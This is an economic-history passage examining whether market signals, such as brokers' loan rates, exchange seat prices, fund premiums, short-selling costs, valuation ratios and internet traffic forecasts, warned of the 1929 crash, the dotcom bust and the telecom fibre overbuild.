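*In Search of Stock Market Bubbles* (Stone, Liu and Santoni, 1995) disputes that the premium lenders charged on brokers' loans showed fear of a bubble. Lenders had charged a similar premium in late 1919 and 1920, when share prices were generally falling. Statistical tests found no break during 1928 and 1929 in the relationship between the rates on brokers' loans and on bankers' acceptances (short-term trade loans that a bank guarantees). Rates on call loans and fixed-term loans did not move relative to each other as they would have if lenders had feared a bubble. The premium also disappeared several weeks before the crash of 29 October.

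The episode of 1919–20 was not clearly a false alarm. White (2004), in *Bubbles and Busts*, counts 1920 among the fifteen major American crashes of the twentieth century, so lenders were probably right to distrust shares as security. But prices had already started to fall when lenders reacted, and their rates gave hardly any advance warning. The premium is harder to defend as a warning signal in 1929, because it disappeared shortly before the worst days. Still, the market had already peaked on 3 September, and many brokers had begun to reduce their own exposure that month.

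Rappoport and White tested whether their estimated bubble helped to explain share prices after allowing for dividends. It did in most versions of the test but narrowly failed the strictest, which allowed for the use of share prices in estimating the bubble. They accepted that lenders and investors might have been responding to some rare event that both expected, such as a vote in Congress on taxing shares, but found none that was widely discussed before the crash. Replying to the critics in *Stock Market Bubbles?*, White (1995) grouped the dispute with other puzzles in share prices, which some economists attribute to fads and others to models that leave something out.

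Their exchange does not settle what caused the premium. Federal Reserve pressure on banks could also have made loans scarce and expensive, although the premium appeared more than a year before the Board's public warning of February 1929. Lenders' fear remains the most natural explanation, because lenders were also asking for more security and shorter commitments. They did not need to know when the crash would come, and they nearly doubled their lending before it did.

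### Seats on the exchange

A broker had to own a seat on the New York Stock Exchange to trade on its floor. The price of a seat depended on the profits brokers expected from future trading, so rising share prices and heavier trading should have made seats more expensive. In a 2006 study, White examined whether seat prices rose as much as they should have.

White estimated how seat prices on the New York Stock Exchange had responded to share prices and trading volume from 1920 to 1927, and used the result to forecast later seat prices. He adjusted for an expansion in February 1929, when the exchange gave each of its 1,100 members a quarter of a new seat, creating 275 more. By the summer of 1929, the cumulative return on seats was more than 20% below the forecast. In July, a seat cost $575,000 on an adjusted basis, compared with a forecast of $675,000. Seats on the New York Curb Exchange, the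 second-largest market, also cost far less than he forecast from early 1929. Seats on the regional exchanges were sold too rarely for a similar comparison.

White's preferred explanation for the shortfall was that brokers thought the market was too high. The extra seats might also explain it, because they spread the same business among more brokers. But by his rough calculation, the exchange's trading profits rose from $411 million in 1928 to $586 million in 1929, which is about 14% more per seat even after the expansion. Established members may also have been glad to sell to newcomers.

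The brokers may have noticed that many shares had already stopped rising. An index that economists later built, which weights every share on the exchange equally, peaked in February 1929. That was six months before the Dow peaked, according to the month-end figures in White's comparison of the 1920s and 1990s.

The evidence from seats is weaker than the 20% figure suggests. White's equation for 1920 to 1927 explained only about 5% of the monthly variation in returns on seats, so its forecasts for 1929 could easily have been off by 20%. Actual prices rose from June until early October, so anyone watching them would have seen nothing alarming. On 26 September J. P. Morgan and his son sold their quarter-seats for $125,000 each, equivalent to $500,000 for a whole seat, the highest inflation-adjusted price ever paid. John D. Rockefeller got the same price a week later. White could not say whether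 the sellers had been shrewd or lucky, and the two men who bought four quarters to make up a whole seat had as much at stake as the sellers.

In White's own test, the prices of stock exchange seats did not help to predict returns on shares. Brokers paid unusually high prices for seats in the year before the crash of 1987, the opposite of what they did in 1929. Before the crash of 2000 they were cautious, as in 1929, and seat prices had fallen 25% from their August 1999 high by the time the Nasdaq peaked. Even when seat prices moved in the right direction before a crash, they did not indicate how far shares would fall.

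### Funds that cost more than their contents

The investment trusts that Fisher thought had made shares safer were mostly closed-end funds. Such a fund issues a limited number of its own shares, and an investor who wants to leave has to sell them to someone else. Anyone with a list of the fund's holdings can compare their total market value with the price of the fund, without forecasting future profits. If a fund that owns $100 of shares for each of its own shares sells at $147, buyers are paying a 47% premium for something they could buy directly.

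*The Stock Market Bubble of 1929* (De Long and Shleifer, 1991) found that this was the median premium for established funds in the third quarter of 1929, compared with 37% in the first quarter. By December most of the funds sold for less than their holdings were worth, and the median discount was 8%. Such funds have usually sold at a discount since the Second World War.

Promoters responded by creating more funds, and sold about $1 billion of them in August and September 1929. The Lehman Corporation offered shares at $104, each backed by $100 of assets, and the price immediately rose to $126. Goldman Sachs set up a fund that owned a large part of a second fund, which in turn invested heavily in a third. If two layers of funds each sell for 50% more than their assets are worth, an investor in the top fund pays $2.25 for each dollar of underlying shares.

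De Long and Shleifer estimated how overpriced the whole market was by comparing the median premium in each quarter with the gap between the S&P index and an estimate of what dividends justified. Each extra percentage point of premium went with an index about 0.47% higher relative to that estimate. They took a 15% discount as normal, so July's premium of about 45% was 60 points too high. Multiplying 60 by 0.47 gives 28, and they concluded that shares were about 30% overpriced. Two simpler methods of valuing shares put the overpricing at 45% and 80%.

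Prices have to fall 23% to remove an overvaluation of 30%, and 44% to remove one of 80%. The S&P index fell 33% between September and December 1929, which is within that range. But nobody could have made this calculation in the summer of 1929, because it depends on a few quarterly figures, most of them from after the crash, and on a normal discount taken from decades later.

Investors in 1929 rarely knew exactly how far an investment trust's price exceeded the value of its assets, because most trusts kept their holdings secret on the grounds that outsiders would copy them. Even so, McNeel's Financial Service, a Boston firm, warned of the premiums that year in advertisements asking investors whether they were "paying $800 for General Electric" when they bought trusts. *The Magazine of Wall Street* saw no cause for alarm. On 21 September it told readers that 40 to 50% above the value of the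 assets might be a fair price for a fund earning 10% a year, and that a fund earning 20% might be worth far more. The heads of a few companies said openly that their own shares were too expensive, including, in 1928, A. P. Giannini, whose Bancitaly later became Bank of America.

High premiums had also appeared long before the peak. Investors' Equity, a closed-end fund, sold for 71% more than its holdings were worth in late 1927 and 166% more a year later. Closed-end funds had existed in the United States only since 1923 or 1924, so nobody, including the buyers who were risking their own money, could check what had happened after earlier premiums.

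### Options and short selling

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price until a set date. Options cost more when sellers expect large price movements, so economists can use an option's price to estimate the expected movement, which they call implied volatility. If traders had feared a crash in 1929, options should have become more expensive beforehand.

American newspapers in the 1920s quoted too few options for anyone to check directly whether traders there expected the crash. *British Stock Market Volatility* (Chen and Grossman, 2022) uses options on shares in London, whose prices appeared in the Financial Times. Implied volatility was stable from 1926 until the crash and then rose from 42% to 69%, so London's option traders gave no warning. The study has only two observations from after the crash, and its sample of British shares shows little about what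 New Yorkers expected.

Old option prices also need careful handling, because a high price may simply reflect a more expensive market. Mixon (2009), in *Option markets and implied volatility*, studied New York options from the 1870s, when brokers sold a one-month option for a standard $1 a share plus commission and negotiated the price at which the buyer could trade. He estimated that for a share with a volatility of 30%, buyers then paid as if it were 54%, compared with 36% on a modern exchange.

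Short sellers make the most direct bet on a fall in share prices. They leave the money from selling a borrowed share with the share's lender as security, and normally earn interest on it. When many people want to borrow the same share, the interest drops and may become a daily fee. In the 1920s the New York Stock Exchange had a market for borrowing shares, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed its rates every day. In *Short Sale Constraints and Stock Returns*, Jones and Lamont (2001) collected these rates for an average of 80 shares from 1926 to 1933.

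The rates were informative about individual shares. Brokers used this market mostly when they couldn't borrow a share from their own customers, so a share's first appearance on the list suggested unusual demand from people betting against it. Shares new to the list then returned 1 to 2% a month less than others of similar size. But borrowing could also be expensive for other reasons. In February 1927, borrowing a share in one small railway briefly cost $7 a day because three companies had been buying up its shares to take control.

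For the whole market, the rates were falsely reassuring. The proportion of shares on which short sellers earned no interest or paid a fee fell steadily from 1926 to 1929, so betting against the market became cheaper as the crash approached. Jones and Lamont suggest that unwillingness, rather than cost, kept investors from making this bet. Short sellers had lost money as prices rose in 1928 and 1929, and according to a 1932 book they quote, few people before the crash "had the hardihood to sell short". In 1929 the exchange counted short sales only on 12 November, when they amounted to 0.15% of all its shares.

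## Warnings about internet shares, 1995 to 2000

Few people sold short before the crash of 1929, but in the late 1990s several famous investors bet against American technology shares or refused to own them, and lost money or clients as a result. They were right that prices were too high. The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by 9 October 2002. But people had been warning about prices since 1995, and investors who acted on the earliest warnings would have done better to ignore them.

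### Which warnings paid

The table compares share prices at the time of each call with their later peak and low, using rounded closing levels. For the calls by Dalio, Lynch and Buffett, it shows the price range for the year in which they spoke, and for Cohen's March call it shows the Nasdaq's range for that month.

| Call | Date | S&P 500 then | Further rise to the peak of 1,527 | Change to the 2002 low of 777 | Nasdaq then (peak 5,049) | Change to the 2002 low of 1,114 |
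|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio and Peter Lynch warn | 1995 | 459–622 | 146% to 233% | +25% to +69% | 744–1,070 | +4% to +50% |
| Howard Marks warns | 25 November 1996 | 757 | 102% | +3% | 1,280 | −13% |
| John Campbell and Robert Shiller warn | 3 December 1996 | 748 | 104% | +4% | 1,300 | −14% |
| Alan Greenspan warns | 5 December 1996 | 744 | 105% | +4% | 1,300 | −14% |
| Warren Buffett explains why he won't buy | 1999 | 1,212–1,469 | 4% to 26% | −36% to −47% | 2,208–4,069 | −50% to −73% |
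| Marks warns again | January 2000 | 1,455 | 5% | −47% | 4,131 | −73% |
| Abby Joseph Cohen reassures | 28 January 2000 | 1,360 | 12% | −43% | 3,887 | −71% |
| Barron's warns | 20 March 2000 | 1,457 | 5% | −47% | 4,610 | −76% |
| Cohen raises her target | March 2000 | about 1,500 | 2% | −48% | 4,458–5,049 | −75% to −78% |
| Franco Modigliani warns | 31 March 2000 | 1,499 | none | −48% | 4,573 | −76% |

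Anyone who sold on a warning from 1999 or 2000 could buy back at a much lower price in October 2002. The 1996 warnings are borderline. As Hoenig (2026) points out in *What Is a Market Bubble?*, the S&P 500 at its lowest was still above its level when Shiller gave his warning, but the Nasdaq had fallen about 14% below its level at that time. Selling on a 1995 warning would not have paid off on either index. The Economist reports that the Nasdaq rose nearly twelvefold from the start of 1995 and was still at twice its starting level after the crash. Those figures fit the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, better than the full index in the table, which rose nearly sevenfold.

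Someone who sold their shares on the day of Greenspan's 1996 speech and held short-term government debt would have earned roughly 28% in interest by October 2002, while someone who kept the shares would have gained about 13%, including dividends. By the summer of 2003, the shares were ahead again.

All the warnings of 1995 and 1996 were false alarms if each is given two years to come true. After the peak, the Nasdaq lost two-thirds of its value by April 2001, but the S&P 500 narrowly missed the usual threshold of a 40% fall within two years. It was down 37% in September 2001 and took another year to fall to half its peak value.

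### What the forecasters claimed

Most of the early warnings contained no testable prediction. Dalio, founder of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, said in 1995 that the American market was approaching "a blow-off phase". Lynch, former manager of Fidelity's Magellan fund, said that too few investors were worried.

Marks (1996), in *Will It Be Different This Time?*, listed warning signs for clients of his investment firm, Oaktree. Lenders were less careful, cab drivers wanted to talk about hot stocks, and a foundation that had long kept 80% of its money in bonds had given up and put everything into shares. But Marks also wrote that he could not say whether or when the market would fall, or how far. He wondered whether living through the crash of 1973–74 had made him too cautious, and he told clients that Oaktree was always fully invested, a policy that would have kept anyone who copied it, despite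 his warnings, from missing the boom.

Marks quoted several company heads as examples of complacency. The chairman of the oil company Amoco had said he saw no reason why the economic recovery couldn't last until the turn of the century, and it lasted until March 2001.

Marks's second warning was much better timed. At the start of January 2000 he wrote that the evidence of a speculative market in technology shares was "overwhelming", and that saying so felt like standing in front of a freight train. The Nasdaq peaked about ten weeks later. In Oaktree's *Taking the Temperature*, he lists this memo among five that he sent to a reporter, partly because their calls had turned out to be right. The 1996 memo is not on the list. He calls another warning, from 2004, "way-too-early". His son attributes the good record to Marks having made only five calls in 50 years, all at extremes. Speaking up only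 at extremes may well be a good policy, but the 1996 memo shows that Marks's complete record includes more than those five warnings.

Modigliani, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1985, argued that the boom couldn't last. Norris (2000), in *Modigliani's Message*, reports his view that buying was rational in a sense, because people bought shares expecting prices to rise, and their buying pushed prices up. Once they stopped expecting a rise, nobody would want to hold an overvalued share, and prices would collapse. Modigliani also thought share prices implied impossible growth. If profits are a tenth of national income and grow at 7% a year while the economy grows at 3%, they take up all of it in about sixty years.

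Modigliani gave no date for the collapse, which had already started when he spoke. But Lamont's *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* reports that he had begun selling shares about a year earlier and accepted that he would be wrong if no collapse came. The S&P 500 was at about 1,290 when he began selling. He missed a further rise of 19%, but by October 2002 he could have bought back at 40% below his selling price.

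The best-known optimist was Cohen, the market strategist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Lamont quotes press coverage of the Davos meeting in January 2000, where Cohen said that American shares were not overvalued. Two months later she raised her year-end target for the S&P 500 to 1,575, only 5% above its level that day. Her forecast was easier to score than most of the warnings. The index ended the year at 1,320, and Hoenig notes that it took 13 years to close above her target.

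Some optimists went much further, including James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, who published *Dow 36,000* in 1999. White opened his comparison of the 1990s with the 1920s by quoting the book's claim that "history is continually repudiated." The Dow ended 1999 below 11,500 and did not reach 36,000 until November 2021.

### The cost of being early

George Soros's hedge fund firm bet against internet shares. The Economist reports that by 1999 its main fund had lost $700 million on these short positions, and that clients had withdrawn billions of dollars. Stanley Druckenmiller, the firm's chief investment officer, admitted that it had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble".

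A short seller's losses have no limit, and in this boom they grew extremely fast. The index of internet shares in Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* rose from 200 to 830 in the year to November 1999. A fund that sold $100 million of these shares short at the start of that year would have owed shares worth $415 million at the end. By the end of 2000 the index had fallen back to its level at the beginning of 1998, which was 100. The fund would then have made about $50 million, if its lenders and clients had tolerated a loss of $315 million in November 1999.

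Soros's firm reversed its position and raised technology shares from less than 20% to about 60% of its stock portfolio in the third quarter of 1999, according to Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*. It profited from the last part of the boom, and new clients brought in money. But it was still heavily invested when prices fell, and clients then withdrew money again.

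Julian Robertson, the head of Tiger Management, kept his clients out of the boom and had to close the firm in March 2000. He had earned his clients an average of 25% a year over two decades and was managing $21 billion in 1998. Tiger sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999, and Brunnermeier and Nagel's analysis of the returns on one of its funds suggests it was also betting against them. In October 1999 Robertson made clients wait six months instead of three to take out their money, but they still withdrew about a quarter of that fund's assets in the last three months of the year.

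In London, Tony Dye ran investments at Phillips and Drew, a fund manager owned by the Swiss bank UBS. He had thought shares too expensive since the mid-1990s and kept billions of pounds of his clients' money in cash. Many clients left, and so did Dye early in 2000, weeks before technology shares peaked.

Buffett had done badly too. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, had trailed the Nasdaq by an average of 15 percentage points a year over five years. He could wait because his shareholders could sell their shares to other people but couldn't take money out of the business. Robertson and Dye held much the same opinion as Buffett, and the main difference was that their clients could withdraw their money.

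### What hedge funds did

Hedge fund managers, who can buy or sell short almost anything and take a share of the profits, were arguably the people best equipped to recognize a bubble. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the holdings of 53 of them from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports of American shares that institutions managing more than $100 million must file with the regulator. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998, so that funds that did well in the boom were no more likely to be included.

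The paper defines technology shares as those of the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest share prices relative to sales. It compares prices with sales because many of the companies had no profits. These shares quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

In March 2000, technology shares made up 31% of hedge funds' reported portfolio, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds had raised their proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, while the market's rose only from 14% to 17%. Technology shares then almost doubled in price by February 2000.

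The reports leave out short positions, so the funds might have been betting against technology in other ways. Brunnermeier and Nagel tested this with the funds' monthly returns, using the equation

R = α + β × M + γ × (T − M),

where R is the return on the funds, M the return on the whole market and T the return on technology shares. β measures how closely the funds moved with the market, and γ measures any extra exposure to technology. α is the average return that neither explains. For one fund from each of the five largest managers, β was 0.42 and γ was 0.17. If technology makes up a proportion m of the market, the funds' proportion, after subtracting short positions, is m + (γ / β) × (1 − m). With m at about 15%, this comes to 49%. The funds were selling short, but mostly to protect themselves against a fall in the market as a whole.

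Even the few funds that specialized in short selling did not single out technology shares until after July 1999. They managed only 0.3% of all hedge fund money.

The funds were better at choosing when to sell shares in individual companies. Technology shares peaked at different times: 207 in the last quarter of 1999, 285 in the next quarter and 198 in the third quarter of 2000. Brunnermeier and Nagel aligned the companies by the date each one peaked. One quarter before the peak, hedge funds held 0.54% of the average company's shares. By the end of the peak quarter they held 0.40%, and the figure kept falling.

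An imaginary fund that copied the hedge funds' technology holdings at the end of each quarter beat similar shares by 4.5% over the next quarter. Copying their other holdings earned almost nothing extra. Nobody could have run such a fund, because managers have 45 days to report their holdings.

Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers knew prices would eventually fall and traded accordingly. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that their study, which covers only 12 quarters, has little power to separate skill from luck. Given the margin of error, the 4.5% could be anything from about zero to 9%. The result also reflects the managers' choice of shares rather than their timing of the whole boom. A manager who could time the boom would have sold technology shares in March 2000, when the hedge funds still had 31% of their portfolio in them. The managers were good at moving from shares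 that were about to fall into shares that had further to rise, which would not help a forecaster who has to name a date.

Investors can sensibly stay in a market they know is overpriced. Suppose a share costs twice what it is worth, and each month it has a 10% chance of losing half its price and a 90% chance of gaining 10%. Holding it earns 4% a month on average (0.9 × 10% minus 0.1 × 50%). If the chance of collapse rises above one in six, holding it loses money on average. A manager who thinks the market is overpriced therefore has to guess when the chance has passed that level, but doesn't need to know when the boom will end.

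No single fund could have ended the boom by selling. The largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while the companies on the Nasdaq were worth over $5 trillion, so each manager had to guess when the others would sell. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found evidence that they eventually sold together. Institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did until March 2000, and then sold heavily while individuals bought faster than before.

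### Why valuation ratios failed as a timing signal

Campbell and Shiller based their 1996 warning on the ratio of share prices to companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. According to Project Syndicate, the S&P 500 then stood at 29 times those earnings.

A simplified version of the argument shows why they expected poor returns. If the ratio falls from 29 to 15, near its long-run average, over ten years, prices lose about 6.4% a year relative to earnings, because (15/29)^(1/10) is 0.936. American shares normally return about 6% a year after inflation, so investors would earn roughly nothing, as Shiller predicted. From the same starting ratio, prices could also nearly halve if the ratio fell to 15 in a single year, or the ratio could rise first and investors could make a great deal of money before they lost it.

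The ratio instead climbed to about 44 by the end of 1999. In October 2002 Shiller's forecast looked excellent, since people who had held shares since December 1996 had earned about nothing after inflation, even with dividends included. But the market then recovered, and over the full decade investors earned about 6% a year after inflation, the usual return. Project Syndicate attributes this about equally to faster productivity growth, a shift of income from wages to profits, and investors' greater willingness to take risks. It argues that none of these changes was obvious in 1996, though there were signs of the first. It concludes that Shiller's forecast was reasonable but betting heavily on it was dangerous.

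Some economists at the time understood the limits of valuation ratios. In 1998 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago wrote that high share prices relative to dividends tended to precede low returns over five years. It added that the adjustment was usually gradual, and that high prices did not necessarily mean a crash was coming soon.

The Economist compared the ratio of prices to ten-year earnings with the S&P 500's later returns, using starting points since 1990. A high ratio clearly went with low returns over the next ten years, but the ratio had no correlation with returns over the next year, so it cannot be used to date a crash. The ten-year result is weaker than it looks, because the periods overlap and 1990 to 2024 contains only three separate decades, but economists have found the same pattern in much longer records.

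Valuation was more useful for judging how far prices could fall. Hoenig reports that in March 2000 the S&P 500 cost 28.3 times the past year's earnings, compared with an average of 17.0 over the previous 20 years. If the ratio had returned to that average with earnings unchanged, the index would have fallen 40%. Earnings also dropped, and the index fell 49%.

Internet companies were far more expensive than the rest of the market. Ofek and Richardson calculated in 2002 that prices at the peak made sense only if the whole sector grew faster than some of the fastest-growing companies in history, and if shareholders accepted no return for decades. Many of these shares had already looked unreasonably expensive in 1998, well before the peak.

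### New shares and insiders' shares

Companies sell more new shares when prices are high, so a surge in these sales is a possible warning. The United States had 501 initial public offerings (companies' first sales of shares to the public) in 1999. Ofek and Richardson found that the public bought more internet shares from companies and their insiders in the five months from October 1999 than in the previous 21 months. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, found that companies' sales of internet shares peaked at $9.7 billion in February 2000, a month before prices did. An investor who noticed the surge and sold at the end of 1999 would have sold about ten weeks before the Nasdaq peaked and missed a further 24% rise.

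When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early backers usually agree to a lock-up, a fixed period, most often six months, in which they can't sell their shares. The typical internet company sold only about 18% of its shares at first, so the rest came onto the market when the lock-up expired.

Ofek and Richardson think that these lock-ups help to explain both the boom and the crash. Because so few shares were in circulation, pessimists had trouble borrowing them to sell short, so prices mainly reflected the views of optimists, who could buy freely. In February 2000 short sellers earned an average of 4.3% interest on the cash they left as security for internet shares, compared with 5.4% for other shares. A lower rate means that shares are harder to borrow, and by this measure 46% of internet shares were as hard to borrow as the hardest tenth of the market.

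Insiders then became free to sell their shares as lock-ups expired. More than $70 billion of internet shares were released in January 2000, and the total since the start of 1998 reached almost $300 billion by the summer. Before the crash, internet shares performed up to 35% worse relative to the sector around and after the end of a lock-up than in the six months before it. Ofek and Richardson concluded that there were too many shares for sale for optimistic investors to keep prices up.

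Schultz disagreed that the new supply of shares caused the collapse. A portfolio of all internet shares lost 58% between 10 March and 17 April 2000, but companies whose insiders could now sell lost less than those still under lock-up. Internet shares also did not fall more on days when many lock-ups expired. Schultz found that a company's shares lost about 7% around the end of its lock-up, but this drop was too small, and affected too few companies at once, to explain the crash.

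The disagreement is partly about whether a fall in one company's shares affects the others. Ofek and Richardson suggest that when insiders sold some shares, investors lost faith in the whole sector, which would also have lowered the share prices of companies whose insiders were still locked up. Schultz's comparison cannot rule this out. But if loss of faith caused most of the fall, nobody could have predicted its timing from the dates when lock-ups expired.

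The calendar was public, and anyone could have added up the shares due for release in early 2000. Their total dollar value makes the signal look clearer than it was, since that total peaked partly because share prices did.

### Companies running out of cash

The most specific warning of the period was Willoughby's *Burning Up*, in the American financial weekly Barron's. It predicted that the internet bubble would burst for many companies, probably before the end of 2000. The prediction was based on a survey by Pegasus Research International, which compared the cash that 207 internet companies held at the end of 1999 with their spending. If they kept spending at the same rate, 51 of them would run out of cash within 12 months.

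The calculation divides a company's cash by its monthly losses to estimate how many months the cash will last. Pegasus assumed that revenue and spending would stay at their levels from the last quarter of 1999. Several companies disputed the results, as The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* (2000) and InternetNews' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention* reported. Two fair objections were that a single quarter could be unusual and that some companies had raised money since December. Amazon had ten months of cash on the survey's figures, but it had just borrowed $690 million, enough for 21 months.

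Willoughby's forecast for eToys came close. It gave the company 11 more months, to February 2001, and eToys shut down in March. Other companies lasted longer than expected from their cash because they found buyers or cut their spending. The online grocer Peapod had perhaps a month left when a Dutch supermarket group agreed to invest. CFO reported that the 15 companies closest to running out of cash in a later Pegasus survey should have done so in the last quarter of 2000, but many took "evasive action".

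The survey appeared ten days after the Nasdaq peaked, so it could hardly have caused the fall, but it may have made things worse for the companies it named. Three months later, a follow-up article, *Up In Smoke* (Willoughby, 2000), quoted the finance chief of Netzee, who said the first article had caused his company "untold nightmares". By then the market value of internet shares had halved, from $1.4 trillion to $693 billion, and companies had withdrawn or postponed 14 share sales. Companies that could no longer raise money had to live on the cash they had, so 66 now faced running out within a year.

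A company can lose money for years as long as people keep buying its shares, so low cash alone was not a reason for the boom to end. An investor quoted in the first article said that the rate of spending matters only when the share price "comes unglued". The survey was a better guide to which companies would fail after a crash than to when the crash would come. The same calculation in 1998 would have found many companies that were short of cash but about to raise plenty more.

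### Buying at the top

Someone who bought American technology shares in March 2000, at the worst possible moment, and held them was ahead of the whole American market at the end of 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026) summarizes the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, which the bank UBS publishes with three academics. Over the 29 years to the end of 2025, American technology shares returned 14.1% a year and the whole American market 10.0%. At those rates, a dollar grows to about $46 in technology and $16 in the market.

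This result applies only to an investor who held the whole sector for 25 years. The sector's membership changes, so the return includes companies that became large long after 2000 and excludes further losses from those that disappeared. Someone who had invested only in eToys would have lost everything. The calculation also ends during the AI boom, when technology shares were again very expensive, and a large fall in those shares could reverse the comparison.

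## Traffic forecasts and the telecommunications building boom

Internet companies got most of the attention in the late 1990s, but the firms that built the networks spent far more. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, puts the real investment of American dotcoms at $10 billion to $20 billion and that of American telecommunications firms at about $150 billion, or 1.5% of a year's national output. Much of the building depended on a forecast that internet traffic would keep doubling every 100 days. Unlike most claims about share prices, that forecast could be tested with simple arithmetic. Two researchers at AT&T published evidence against it in 1998, but the building went on for another three years.

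### What the companies built

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, and hundreds of companies entered the market. Dreazen reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, that more than a dozen firms also built long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin glass strands that carry data as light. In Europe, mobile operators paid governments about $150 billion in 2000 for licences to run third-generation phone networks. Odlyzko calls this a transfer from shareholders to governments, since the money built nothing.

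Companies borrowed heavily to do this. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's debt at $650 billion at the time, and Noam (2006) puts the worldwide debt at more than $1 trillion. Equipment manufacturers lent money to the start-ups that bought from them. In strategy+business' *Irrational Exuberance*, consultants describe how a manufacturer's finance department was supposed to examine a customer's business plan before granting credit, but its sales department wanted to close the deal and often got its way.

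Investors valued the new local companies by how many cities they served and how much they had spent on equipment, so the companies built ahead of demand. The market shares they planned to win added up to 20 times actual demand. Forecasters in the 1840s made a similar mistake by counting the same railway passengers more than once.

Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000, when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*. Odlyzko dates the building phase from 1998 to 2001, and American businesses' spending on computers, software and communications equipment was already falling in 2001, so spending peaked within about a year of share prices. The gap was longer in the railway booms, at three years in the 1830s and two in the 1840s, probably because railway shareholders still owed instalments they had promised, while telecommunications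 firms had to stop building when they could no longer borrow. Defaults on American high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to fail, peaked in the third quarter of 2002.

### Doubling every 100 days

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links between local networks. In 1997 the software firm Inktomi published a paper that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as estimating that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in April 1998. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the department's reference to Inktomi and from there to O'Dell. Dreazen found that WorldCom was also the only source for the figure in reports by the Federal Communications Commission.

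A quantity that doubles every 100 days multiplies by about 12.6 in a year and by about 310,000 in five years. One that doubles every year multiplies by 32 in five years. The table shows traffic growing at both rates from the end of 1997, alongside the estimates of American backbone traffic in Odlyzko (2002), *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

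| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days | Traffic if it had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 4.9–7.9 million | 20,000–32,000 |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 62–99 million | 40,000–64,000 |
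| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 780 million–1.2 billion | 80,000–128,000 |

The claim had once been roughly true. Web browsers and flat-rate internet access brought in millions of new users, and traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, equivalent to doubling every 110 days. Growth then slowed sharply, but executives kept using the old rate. In a talk at Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell predicted growth of a million or ten million times over the next five years.

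People still disagree about what UUNET's staff meant. WorldCom later told Dreazen that the number referred to the capacity of its own network. Odlyzko agrees that O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were mostly talking about UUNET's capacity after 1997. Yu (2010), replying on the same mailing list, remembered the figure as a measurement of UUNET's own traffic over a limited period and thought it unfair to assume anyone had deliberately misled the public. But Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which can't be read as a statement about one company's capacity.

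### How two researchers measured the traffic

The US National Science Foundation funded the main internet backbone until the mid-1990s and published its traffic data. The private companies that took over kept theirs secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, estimated the traffic at the end of 1997 in three ways.

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated total traffic in three ways. First, about 20 million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month and downloading at 5,000 bits a second, would generate about 1,000 terabytes a month. Businesses had more computers than homes did, so total traffic was probably at least 2,000 terabytes. Second, the public exchange points where networks hand traffic to one another carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30% of the total, which would make the total 4,000. Third, the telephone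 company MCI said it was carrying 170 terabytes a week. If its share of all backbone traffic was between 20% and 30%, the total was between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes a month.

All three calculations depend on guesses, but the growth rate is more certain than the level of traffic. Traffic through the public exchange points was doubling each year. For total traffic to have grown 12.6 times in a year, the share passing through those points would have had to drop from 30% to about 5%. MCI and several universities and companies also reported that their traffic was doubling each year.

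Coffman and Odlyzko expected traffic to keep doubling each year for at least a decade, and data to overtake telephone calls on American long-distance networks around 2002. At the end of 1997 those calls amounted to about 40,000 terabytes a month and were growing 8% a year. At that rate they would reach about 59,000 by the end of 2002. The estimates in the table passed that level in 2001 or 2002, so the forecast held, though Odlyzko had helped to produce those estimates. The growth rate was about to fall, however. Vint Cerf, a WorldCom executive who had helped to design the internet, told Dreazen that traffic might grow by as little as 40% in 2003.

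### From traffic to fibre

The companies made a second mistake, which Odlyzko pointed out in 2002. They applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only about 10% of the network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year. Private lines leased by businesses, together with similar data services, used the other 45% and were growing 40% a year. Over four years, these rates would multiply telephone traffic by 1.5, private data traffic by 3.8, internet traffic by 16 and total traffic by four.

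Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of long-distance fibre fivefold. New equipment that sent many colours of light down a single strand also raised each strand's potential capacity a hundredfold. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been too small. The building plans were a sensible response to an incorrect estimate of traffic growth.

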